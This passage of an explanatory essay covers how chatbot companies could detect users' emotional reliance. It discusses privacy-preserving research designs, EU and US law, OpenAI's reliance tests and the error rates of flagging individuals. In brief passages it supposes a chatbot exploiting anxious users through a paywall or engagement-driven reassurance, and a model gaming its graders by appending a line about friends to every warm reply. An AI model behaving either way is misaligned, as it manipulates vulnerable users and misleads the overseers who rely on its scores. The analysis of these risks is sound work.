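Someone would have to follow users' private conversations for months to find out whether people who apologise to an assistant later withdraw from others. Most users would see the risk in that, since they know what they have confided. Wang and colleagues describe a less obvious risk. Their findings on attachment anxiety suggest that how people write may also disclose something private, even when they only want help with homework. Privacy protection for chatbots concentrates on what people say, such as their names and addresses.

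It is much harder for someone to avoid sounding anxious than to avoid mentioning a breakup. Wang and colleagues point out that the usual advice, to remove unnecessary personal details before sending a message, doesn't work for style because the signal is spread across hundreds of ordinary words.

The claim about homework is the least certain part of the argument because a few personal messages could explain the differences in word counts.

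### What a weak signal can do

Correlations of about 0.3 allow only weak inferences about any one person, and Wang and colleagues say their results hold only for groups. But a company with millions of users may not need its inferences about individuals to be accurate.

Wang and colleagues put the share of anxiously attached adults at about 20%. Suppose a company with 10 million users picks the million who use the most emotional words. If emotional word use and attachment anxiety have a correlation of 0.3 and both follow bell curves, about 370,000 of them will be among the most anxious fifth of users. A million users picked at random would include about 200,000.

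Nearly doubling the share of likely customers is valuable to an advertiser, and the 630,000 mistakes cost it little. Wang and colleagues imagine a chatbot that puts up a paywall when a user seems to need reassurance, which could be profitable even if it misjudged most of the people it targeted. A safety team would find the same error rate much harder to accept, because each mistake could mean interfering in a harmless conversation.

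The true correlation may be lower than 0.3. Better methods could raise accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred psychological traits from short texts better than human judges did. But the best model in Sehgal and colleagues' study of depression was barely better than chance, even with long histories.

A company could also exploit anxious users without labelling them. A system trained to maximise time spent in the app might end up reassuring certain users because reassurance keeps them there longer, even if nobody at the company knew why.

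### Five ways to study private conversations

Measuring dependence requires repeated observations of the same person, which the designs that hide individuals best tend to make impossible.

| Design | Can researchers read the text? | Can they follow one person? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels stored by account | No | Yes |
| Aggregates only | No | No |
| Aggregates with a mathematical guarantee | No | No |
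| Classifier on the user's device | No | Yes, if the user agrees |
| Donated history | Yes | Yes, for the period it covers |

In OpenAI's platform study, Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers automatically, stored the labels with an internal user identifier, and kept none of the text they classified. The team used the identifier to link heavy users' labels to their survey answers, but not to add any other information about them.

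Nobody on the team had to read an intimate conversation, and the study's files don't contain any. But someone who stole the files might learn that a particular account holder prefers the chatbot to people and fears addiction, since the classifiers look for both. OpenAI could presumably identify that person.

The design let Phang and colleagues follow heavy users over three months, but researchers who have only labels can't check them against the messages. If Ruth's complaint about a spreadsheet formula were mislabeled as distress at losing the assistant, they couldn't discover the mistake by rereading her message.

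**Aggregates only.** Anthropic's research tool Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, reports on groups of conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the main steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. A program groups similar summaries.
3. The system drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group.
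5. Another check removes any description that still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, so a detail that points to a village of 100 people counts. When they audited the results for 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. But they could not offer a mathematical guarantee, because that is difficult to do for rich written descriptions.

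In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio using synthetic medical chats and showed that layered protections without a formal guarantee can leak private details. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring further safeguards. In its August 2026 appendix, it judges such an attack possible but impractical, and reports that testers at Imperial College London could not identify any user from the data Anthropic shared with outside researchers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers were told to assume too weak an attacker.

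Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that Clio never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. This is the greater difficulty for research on reliance, because nobody can use Clio to see whether one user's nightly talks are getting longer.

Minimum group sizes can hide rare behaviour too. Suppose 0.03% of 250,000 conversations, or 75, express distress at losing the assistant. If 40 concern an outage and 35 concern a retired model, a minimum group size of 50 would remove both groups from the results.

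Outside researchers can't easily catch errors either, because they never see the conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the researchers first tested their questions on public WildChat conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories with Claude users. Anthropic removed the results of one question from the Oxford group's data because it suspected faulty wording had distorted them.

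Anthropic's privacy rules for this research do not treat group-level findings as a harm. For example, learning that some Claude users are looking for jobs exposes no individual. Wang and colleagues are concerned about how such findings are used later. From a study showing that anxious people use more emotional words, companies can learn what to look for in everybody else, even if the study exposes none of its participants.

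**Aggregates with a mathematical guarantee.** Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. Suppose M is the analysis, D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and S is any set of possible results. Then:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, including Owen's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Someone who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether Owen's data was included or what he wrote.

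*Urania* (2025) introduced what it calls the first differentially private method for summarising conversations. The method outputs only keywords that several conversations share. This gives a stronger privacy guarantee than Clio's, but researchers lose the phrasing around those keywords, so they can't tell whether "missed" came from "I missed you" or "you missed row seven".

The protection usually requires random noise. With ε at 0.1, a standard method of publishing a count adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. That hardly affects a count of 3,000 affectionate users, but it would obscure a count of ten people who panicked during an outage.

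Heavy users get the least protection if the guarantee covers one conversation at a time. Someone with 50 conversations has a limit of e^(50ε), which is about 148 when ε is 0.1. That is almost no protection for the people who matter most to a study of dependence. Researchers can protect whole users instead, but they must add more noise or use fewer conversations from each person. They could then publish trends across many people, though each release weakens the protection.

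Nguyen and colleagues used local models, which kept donated chats away from outside companies, but the researchers could still read all of them. A stricter design would run the classifier on the user's phone and either send out only a label or show the result only to the user.

The phone could also blur its answer. Suppose it tosses a virtual coin, reports the true label on heads, and answers "yes" or "no" at random on tails. If p is the true share of reliant users, the expected share of "yes" answers is:

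0.25 + 0.5p

If 30% of phones send a "yes", about 10% of users are reliant, but no single response reveals whether that user is. The method works poorly for rare conditions. Estimating a rate of 0.15% to within about 0.1 percentage points would take around three million phones.

A classifier on a user's phone could track signs of emotional reliance for years without sending the user's message history to researchers. But the researchers couldn't then check its labels against the messages. The company that runs the chatbot would usually still have access to the messages, because most assistants process conversations on company servers.

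**Donated histories.** Donation gives researchers the most to work with. The histories that Wang and colleagues collected covered between three months and three years.

Donors agree to share their chats, but Nguyen and colleagues note that the chats may contain sensitive information about partners and relatives who never consented. Redaction can remove a sister's name, but the story about her may still identify her to anyone who knows the family. Redaction also leaves the donor's writing style intact.

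Nguyen and colleagues had permission to publish excerpts but paraphrased them to make donors harder to trace. The researchers who studied teenagers' Reddit posts also paraphrased excerpts for the same reason.

People can also consent to share less than their full message history. Anthropic runs opt-in interviews and says it may compare one participant's answers across several studies to see how their views change. Such interviews could track feelings of dependence without exposing years of messages, but they would rely on people to describe themselves accurately.

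### What European data protection law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, interests or behaviour. Running an attachment classifier on someone's messages and storing the result by account fits this definition. Published totals don't fit it if they are truly anonymous, though a company still has to process personal data to produce them.

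Companies can profile users, but they need a legal basis, which can be consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the user's rights. Users can object to profiling based on legitimate interest. They also have a general right not to face a purely automated decision that affects them significantly, so locking someone out of an account based only on a classifier's output would be riskier than suggesting a break.

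The rules are much stricter for special categories of data, which include data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. A company cannot process this data on the basis of a legitimate interest alone. It needs explicit consent or another specific exception, such as a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in August 2022 that these rules can apply to information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly. The case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian law that required some officials to publish declarations of interests online. The declarations named spouses and partners, so a reader could deduce an official's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing the names therefore counted as processing sensitive data.

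If a classifier recorded that a male user calls his assistant "my boyfriend", someone could infer his sexual orientation from that record, much as they could from a partner's name, even if he was only playing a character.

Later rulings make it hard for companies to defend an inference by arguing that it is unreliable. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In a 2024 case about a German online pharmacy, it held that customers' medicine orders were health data even though the medicines might have been for someone else.

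Wang and colleagues write that the GDPR focuses mainly on explicit identifying information. These rulings show that it covers more than that, but how far it applies to writing style is unsettled. A stored label of "probably depressed" would almost certainly count as health data, while a label for politeness almost certainly would not. It is less clear whether "distressed when the assistant is unavailable" would count.

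Attachment anxiety is an ordinary trait, not an illness, so a label for it may fall outside the GDPR's special categories of data. If so, the inference that most worries Wang and colleagues would receive only the GDPR's general protection.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its GDPR changes are not yet law. National governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before talks could begin.

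The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data but, according to White, the governments kept the existing one. A narrower definition might have let some recipients treat data as anonymous when names had been replaced with identifiers, as in OpenAI's design.

They did accept a broad provision on AI. noyb's *AI* (2026), from a privacy campaign group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, argues that companies could presume a legitimate interest whenever they process personal data "in the context of AI". On that reading, a company could run an attachment classifier on old chats without asking anyone. The group writes as an opponent of the text, which it calls a "digital expropriation". It acknowledges that the text refers to users' existing right to object, but considers this a poor safeguard.

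Supporters present the package as a simplification. White quotes an Irish minister who said it would cut compliance costs while keeping established policy goals. The EU's data protection authorities took a middle position in February 2026. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, they saw no need for a special provision on AI training but asked for clearer rules and a right to object if the provision stayed.

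The proposal would also allow some processing of sensitive data in developing and operating AI. The authorities said this would cover "incidental or residual" data, such as medical details that happen to appear in a training set. A company that deliberately looked for signs of depression would have difficulty arguing that the results were incidental.

### Why the AI Act mostly leaves typed text out

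The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and treats other uses as high-risk. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines say that the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools covers the analysis of how a person types, but not the analysis of emotion in written text. So a program used at work or school that infers affection from the words "I missed you" would probably fall outside the ban, but it would be covered if it inferred affection from the rhythm of the keystrokes.

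Under this definition, a program that detects sadness in the sound of a voice uses biometric data. Phang and colleagues' classifiers worked from transcripts, so they would probably fall outside the definition even though people had spoken the words. Someone could argue that a distinctive writing style is a behavioural characteristic, but that would stretch the definition well beyond the Commission's examples.

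The Council of the EU has handled the Omnibus changes to the AI Act separately from those to the GDPR. The AI changes took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Another part of the AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, and it applies to typed text. The ban covers only vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

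An AI companion that used a lonely 14-year-old's attachment to keep her from sleeping or going to school might well qualify. Wang and colleagues' paywall probably would not if it targeted an anxious but healthy adult and charged ten euros. The Act also bans manipulative and deceptive techniques even when they don't exploit a particular vulnerability, but that ban, too, depends on significant harm. Neither ban prevents a company from building the profile.

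### What American states require

The main US federal health privacy law covers health providers, insurers and their contractors, so it does not usually apply to an ordinary chatbot company. Some states have filled part of the gap:

| State | Rule | Possible effect on reliance markers |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | My Health My Data Act (2023) covers health information inferred from other data, including by machine learning | A company may need consent to infer a mental health condition from chats |
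| Colorado | Privacy rules (2023) cover inferences about mental health conditions | A company generally needs consent |
| California | Privacy law counts inferences about "psychological trends" as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile | Users can ask to see the inferences and opt out of their sale |
| Illinois | A 2025 law stops licensed therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states | Covers therapy, not ordinary chatbot use |

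Under Washington's and Colorado's laws, as under the GDPR, someone has to decide whether reliance on a chatbot is a health condition. California's law avoids this difficulty by covering psychological inferences in general, but it mostly relies on users to exercise their rights, and few people will ask to see a profile they don't know exists.

Wang and colleagues want companies to disclose such profiles in the main interface and give users a page where they can see and correct them. This would help, but it could be unpleasant. A user could open the app and find that they had been labeled anxiously attached, when that label would be wrong for most of the people who received it.

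### Does protection justify profiling without consent?

Supporters of protective profiling can point out that the company already processes every message to answer it, and that a classifier can label messages without any employee reading them. A company that sells emotional support arguably should find out whether its product is hurting people. Asking for consent could also defeat the purpose, because people who hide their chatbot use from their families may be the least likely to opt in. Some laws on companion chatbots already require providers to respond to suicidal messages, which providers can't do without looking for those messages.

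Opponents reply that a label meant to protect users is just as useful for exploiting them. If a safety team records who feels lost without the assistant in order to help them, a sales team could use the same record to charge them more. Nguyen and colleagues warn that monitoring can become surveillance, especially if companies keep the results as lasting profiles or reuse them to increase engagement. Users who know that a program is grading their attachment may also stop confiding in the assistant, and some would then lose the comfort they get from it.

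Profiling users is hard to justify as necessary for their protection when the markers identify so few of the right people. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic response.

On present evidence, there is a reasonable case for measuring reliance without specific consent in aggregate research, where nothing happens to any individual as a result. The case is much weaker for lasting individual profiles. Dependence only becomes visible over weeks or months, so a company can't look for it without keeping some record of each person. By contrast, a program can detect a suicidal message, respond to it and discard the label within one conversation.

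Keeping that record on the user's own device would avoid much of the danger. Owen could see that his talks had grown from ten minutes a night to two hours, and decide for himself whether to tell anyone. The record would not help a user who never switched it on.

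## Could these markers support safety monitoring?

A company could reach those users by checking every account for signs of overreliance. Some companies already test for emotional reliance, but mostly by grading what the chatbot writes. This is much easier than monitoring users because testers can start with conversations in which the user is clearly reliant. A monitoring system has to find such users among millions of others.

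### What companies test now

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models. The tests focus on the exclusive, damaging attachment described earlier. OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to good and bad replies, which it uses to train its models and track how well they do.

In one published example, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to people. The recommended reply encourages contact with others and describes ChatGPT as being there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". But it also offers to be available at any time and ends by asking what makes these conversations easier. Owen might well answer and stay for another half hour.

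In an addendum to GPT-5's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-5 on a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving emotional reliance. An automated grader found 50.7% of replies acceptable from the August 2025 version and 97.6% from the October version, so failures fell by about 95%. OpenAI estimates that they fell by about 80% in real use. Clinicians who graded 507 replies found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the October version than from GPT-4o.

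These three figures are compatible because the clinicians used an older model as their baseline. But the clinicians' result is the only one that clearly comes from human graders, and it is the least impressive of the three. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across OpenAI's mental health tests, so a score of 0.976 shows that the replies follow OpenAI's guide, not that clinicians would approve of 97.6% of them.

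Newer tests use a simulated user who responds to whatever the model writes, and the grader checks every reply instead of only the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, compares two new models with the one they replaced:

| Emotional reliance test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long simulated conversations | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
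| Difficult cases for users under 18 | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |

OpenAI considers the new models comparable to the old one on both tests, and found no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance when it tried the update on real users. Still, small differences near the top of the scale can matter in long conversations. The share of failing replies in the simulations rose from 1.1% to 3.9% for Sol. If each reply failed independently, the chance of at least one failure in a 20-reply conversation would rise from about 20% to 55%. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real gap is likely smaller.

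The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a better result than Sol's on the under-18 test. It also set out a rule, covering users of all ages, that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships. OpenAI warns against comparing scores between system cards because its tests and graders keep changing, so the scores published since 2025 don't form a continuous record.

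Comparable scores for other companies' models are scarce. In August 2026 the research lab Transluce published an independent evaluation of 77 model variants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, but its stated scope did not include emotional reliance. For Claude, the closest equivalent is Sharma and colleagues' two scales for attachment and dependence. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters, a rule that depends on knowing users' ages rather than interpreting their messages.

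### Trends and model comparisons

A company could use markers of reliance to track trends across its platform, compare versions of a model, adjust individual replies or flag particular people. These uses need very different levels of accuracy.

Trends need the least accuracy about individuals, since it doesn't matter who the company misjudges if its error rates stay the same. Even so, errors can hide a change in something rare. Let p be the true share of overreliant users, r the classifier's recall and f its false alarm rate, meaning the share of other users it wrongly flags. Then:

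share flagged = pr + (1 − p)f

Suppose 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment, as OpenAI estimates, and the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It will flag 1.13% of users. If the true rate doubles, it will flag 1.27%, which looks like a small fluctuation. A rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.13% would have the same effect, even if nobody's reliance changed.

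Analysts can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

p = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

To do that, they need to know the false alarm rate, f, very precisely. Measuring a rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points would require checking about 38,000 users who are known not to be overreliant. Common behaviours are much easier to track. If 5% of users wrote affectionate messages and that share doubled, the same classifier's count would rise by more than 80%.

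Comparing two versions of a model is more reliable than comparing two years, because the company can randomly assign users to the versions and run the same classifier on both groups. Most errors then cancel out. Suppose 0.15% of users become overreliant with one version and 0.20% with the other. With the classifier above, the company would need about 900,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a perfect classifier, it would need about 110,000. ChatGPT has enough users for even the larger test, with more than a billion each week according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

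Comparing these markers across model versions fails if a new version changes how people write without changing how much they rely on it. A warmer model might draw more affectionate messages from equally attached users, and the classifier would count the difference as reliance. OpenAI's tests avoid this problem by grading replies to chosen or simulated users, but they don't show whether better replies make real users less reliant.

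### Adjusting a reply

When a classifier only changes the next reply, its mistakes do little harm. If it misreads Ruth's thanks as emotional reliance, the reply containing her spreadsheet formula might end with a slightly odd sentence about friends.

How accurate the classifier must be depends on the costs. Let B be the benefit of responding to someone who is overreliant and C the harm of responding to someone who isn't. Responding does more good than harm on average when the chance that the flag is right is greater than:

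C / (B + C)

If a gentle question helps an overreliant user ten times as much as it annoys anyone else, it is worth asking even when only 9% of flags are correct. If mistakenly restricting an account does as much harm as a correct restriction does good, more than half of the flags must be correct to justify restrictions. These ratios are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the benefits of correct interventions or the harms of mistaken ones for emotional reliance.

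OpenAI already adjusts replies when it detects acute distress. In a post about its plans, OpenAI described sending some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, because such models follow its safety guidelines more consistently. It has also worked on risks that become clear only over time, which is how reliance usually develops. But OpenAI says that work focuses on self-harm and harm to others, and it lists biology and cybersecurity, but not emotional reliance, as areas where it may try similar methods next.

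### Flagging a person

Flagging people needs far more accuracy than the other uses, because so few of them are overreliant. Here is what the same classifier would do with a million users:

| | Overreliant | Not overreliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 12% of the flags are right, although the classifier catches 90% of real cases and correctly clears 99% of everyone else. The general formula is:

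precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

OpenAI compares its own detection problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false alarms in order to catch a useful share of real cases.

With a billion users, the classifier would produce about 11.3 million flags a week, about 10 million of them wrong. If reviewers spent five minutes on each flag, the company would need more than 23,000 full-time reviewers. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.14%.

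Even a 1% false-positive rate is optimistic for a classifier that works from wording. Sehgal and colleagues' model for predicting depression wrongly flagged about a third of the people without at least moderate symptoms. That result may not carry over to overreliance, which has some signs that are much more explicit than pronouns, but those signs only help identify the users who write them.

False flags also accumulate over time. If a classifier checks everyone weekly and its errors are independent from week to week, a user who is never overreliant has a 41% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably keep flagging the same people, such as someone who calls everybody "love", so fewer users would be falsely flagged, but each of them many times.

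A company could improve precision by checking only a group of users in which overreliance is more common. If 5% of its platform's heaviest users were overreliant, 83% of the classifier's flags in that group would be right. But the company would first have to find out the true percentage, and it would miss people who depend on a short conversation every night.

### From a test set to real conversations

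The same arithmetic applies to published detectors. The best detector of emotional dependence that Nguyen and colleagues tested had an F1 of 0.784, with a precision of 0.793 and a recall of 0.775. But a fifth of the messages in its test sets were real cases, compared with 1.4% of the user messages in the donated chats (178 of 12,726).

We can work out the detector's false alarm rate from its test results. For every 100 positive messages there were 400 negatives. It correctly flagged 77.5 of the positives, and a precision of 0.793 means that it also flagged about 20 negatives. That is a false alarm rate of about 5.1%. If both error rates stayed the same elsewhere, its precision would be:

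| Where the detector runs | Messages that are real cases | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets | 20% | 79% |
| All the donated chats | 1.4% | 18% |
| A platform with OpenAI's rate for ChatGPT messages | 0.03% | 0.5% |

If we knew only the F1 and assumed that precision and recall were equal, we would get 17% for the donated chats instead of 18%. The last row is only a rough guide because OpenAI's heightened attachment category is narrower than the emotional dependence code, which includes ordinary comfort.

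A more important assumption is that negatives are as hard to classify in the donated chats as in the test sets. Half of the negatives in the test sets showed some other reliance behaviour, compared with about 8% in the donated chats. The detector's precision in the donated chats would be about 56% if all its false positives came from those harder messages, and about 11% if they all came from ordinary ones. It probably misclassifies the harder messages more often, so the true figure is likely to be above 18%. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading their results as estimates of precision in real use, and call for tests at natural rates.

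Deference looks more promising. The best detector of users who let the AI judge their feelings found 87% of the real cases in its test, with no false alarms. Deference also had the highest rate of accompanying harm in the donated chats, so it is a sensible behaviour to try first. But the test was small, and a detector with no false alarms on 300 negative messages could still have a true false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, only about 37% of its deference flags in the donated chats would be right.

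### Waiting for a pattern

Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to behaviours that recur or combine rather than to single messages. In principle, requiring repetition can greatly improve precision. Suppose the classifier in the million-user example counted only people it flagged in two separate weeks. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 100 people instead of 9,985, and would still catch 1,215 of the 1,500 overreliant users. About 92% of its flags would be right.

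Requiring repeated flags filters out one-off errors but does little about errors caused by a user's lasting habits, because those errors aren't independent. A novelist who writes love scenes this week will probably write more next week. If a wrongly flagged user has a 50% chance of another false flag, requiring a second flag raises precision only from 12% to about 20%.

Combining different kinds of evidence should work better, because a habit that causes one false sign is less likely to cause the others. Owen's affectionate wording could be a habit. It would be stronger evidence of reliance if he also deferred to the assistant about whether to see his friends, and if his sessions had grown from ten minutes to two hours. Nguyen and colleagues want detectors to score these behaviours separately, since a single total would hide which had changed.

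They also suggest that usage records and users' own reports may be better than text for detecting compulsive use, which none of their detectors found.

Comparing users with their own past would also help. Sehgal and colleagues suggest pointing users to help only when they disclose more than is usual for them. A user who has always written "good morning, my dear" would attract no attention, while a brisk user who started doing so might. But someone who was already overreliant when monitoring began would look normal. The comparison also requires the company to keep a record of each person, as the previous section explained.

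### Do gentle responses help?

Nguyen and colleagues propose matching the response to the user's behaviour. If a user repeatedly defers to the AI, it could ask for the user's own view before giving advice, or offer several interpretations instead of one. If a user treats it as their only source of support, it could encourage them to think of other sources. A user who is often distressed about the relationship could get a reminder that the companion's memory or personality may change.

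These proposals are sensible, but the researchers didn't test them, and the last could easily backfire. Hearing that a companion could change at any moment may not calm someone who already fears losing it.

The donated chats include one case in which redirection seems to have both hurt and helped. A woman had been telling her chatbot, Lexa, about trouble with her family and her boyfriend. When it encouraged her to see a therapist, she replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. She also took its advice to talk to other people about her problems, and told it that this had helped her improve as a person. Her messages show that a suggestion is only useful if the person can act on it, but one user's messages can't show how often either result occurs.

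ChatGPT doesn't seem to direct people to professional help much more often when they need it more. In conversations about health or mental health, Sehgal and colleagues found that it did so at a rate of 16.0% for people with fewer symptoms of depression and 16.9% for those with more, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet in a sample weighted towards health topics, the more depressed group sought support in 11.3% of conversations, compared with 5.3% for the others. ChatGPT may have been responding sensibly to each message while missing a pattern that was visible only across months. The researchers warn that people may start to dismiss helpline prompts if they appear often, and suggest lighter measures, such as an optional summary of recurring themes.

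Break reminders have even less evidence behind them. OpenAI added them for long sessions in 2025 but didn't report whether they changed how much people relied on ChatGPT. The experiment with Jessie showed that one line from a chatbot can affect whether people stay for another minute, but it didn't show that one line can change a habit.

A company could test fairly easily whether the gentler response helps users who show a repeated pattern of these markers. It could randomly give that response to half of a group of consenting users, then ask everyone three months later about reliance, distress and contact with friends. It should also ask whether they had moved to another chatbot, because an intervention that drove away the most attached users would otherwise appear to have reduced their reliance.

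### When the words change but the reliance doesn't

Once users know that certain phrases set off a response, some will avoid them. People on social media already write "unalive" to get around filters for talk of suicide. If an assistant gives advice about friendship whenever a user says they prefer it to people, the user may stop saying so. The users with the most to lose from an interruption have the strongest reason to learn which words to avoid, so the classifier could become worst at detecting the people it was built to find.

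Changes to the model can have a similar effect. Suppose a companion app greets returning users with "I missed you", and half of the users who write "I missed you" are only answering the greeting. If the company removes the greeting, the count of users who write the phrase may fall by half even though nobody's attachment has changed. A colder model could also hurt attached users and make them write less warmly. In the trial described earlier, a warmer voice didn't clearly make users more emotional, so the effect won't always appear, but a company can't rule it out after an update.

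The measuring tools also change, and OpenAI acknowledges that its future figures may not be comparable with earlier ones as it refines its definitions and methods. A company could run the old classifier alongside the new one for a few months to see how much of any change in the figures comes from the switch. It would also need people to label a fresh sample of conversations regularly, because an old classifier won't recognise new slang.

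The most serious risk is that a company will try to lower the score without reducing reliance. If executives, regulators or journalists treat a low rate of attachment language as success, the easiest way to achieve it is to discourage the language. Developers could train the model to change the subject when users become affectionate, or narrow the definition of attachment until fewer users meet it. This could happen without bad faith, because a team that sincerely wants to reduce reliance will keep the changes that lower its measure of reliance.

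OpenAI's tests are vulnerable to a milder version of this problem because the same guide shapes both the training and the grading. A model could learn to add a line about real-life friends to every warm reply and score very well, even if users ignored the line. The best protection is to check the scores against evidence that the model can't produce, such as surveys of users, how long they spend with it each night, and how they cope with an outage. If attachment language falls by half but these measures stay the same, the company has probably changed only the language.

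### Who gets flagged by mistake

An average false alarm rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 0.15% of users in each of two groups are overreliant, and the classifier catches 90% of them in both groups but wrongly flags 1% of the other users in the first group and 3% in the second. About 12% of flags would be correct in the first group and 4% in the second, and users in the second group who aren't overreliant would be interrupted three times as often.

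There are good reasons to expect such differences. A person who learned English from textbooks may open with "Dear friend" because that was how letters began in class. Someone practising English with a chatbot every evening will say hello, goodbye and thank you each time, since those phrases are part of what they are practising. Ordinary courtesies in one language can sound intimate when translated into another.

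Autistic users may be misread in a different way. Some find typing much easier than talking face to face, and did long before chatbots existed. "It's easier to talk to you than to people" could be a plain description of that, but a classifier may flag it as a sign that a chatbot is replacing human contact. Encouraging the user to talk to people instead could be useless and insulting. A classifier may also miss strong attachment when someone expresses it in a flat or unusual way.

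The size of these differences is unknown. Nguyen and colleagues studied English-speaking adults and don't report the detectors' accuracy by group. They point out that wrongly labelling reliance as a problem may matter most for people with few other sources of support. A company that wants to use such a detector should measure false alarms separately for different groups. It would need volunteers for this, because it can't fairly guess who is autistic from how they type.

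### What the laws require

Two American states have passed laws specifically about companion chatbots that are already in force. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026:

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal messages | Operators must have a protocol for detecting them and referring users to crisis services | Operators must have and publish a protocol that includes referral to crisis services |
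| Telling users that it's an AI | At the start of an interaction and every three hours | When a reasonable person could be misled |
| Extra rules for known minors | None | A reminder every three hours to take a break, and limits on sexual content |
| Reporting | None | Yearly figures on crisis referrals from July 2027 |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue |

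Neither law requires companies to measure emotional reliance. California requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but has no equivalent for attachment or dependence. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

China's internet regulator went further in draft rules published in December 2025. The draft would have providers of human-like AI services assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene when someone shows extreme emotion or signs of addiction. This involves flagging individuals, the use for which markers are least suited. At the accuracy assumed above, a provider that relied on users' messages to follow such a rule would wrongly flag about seven people for each one it flagged correctly.

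A law could more reasonably require companies to publish the overall rate of overreliance on their platforms, along with their definition of overreliance, the estimated error rates and any changes in method. Outsiders could then judge whether a fall in the rate was real. The requirement would also give companies a reason to keep the published rate low, so regulators would need independent surveys of users to check it.

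The reminders in both laws avoid these problems because they depend on elapsed time rather than what users write. But users can easily fail to trigger them. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. Owen could talk to his assistant for two hours every night for years without reaching the three-hour mark.
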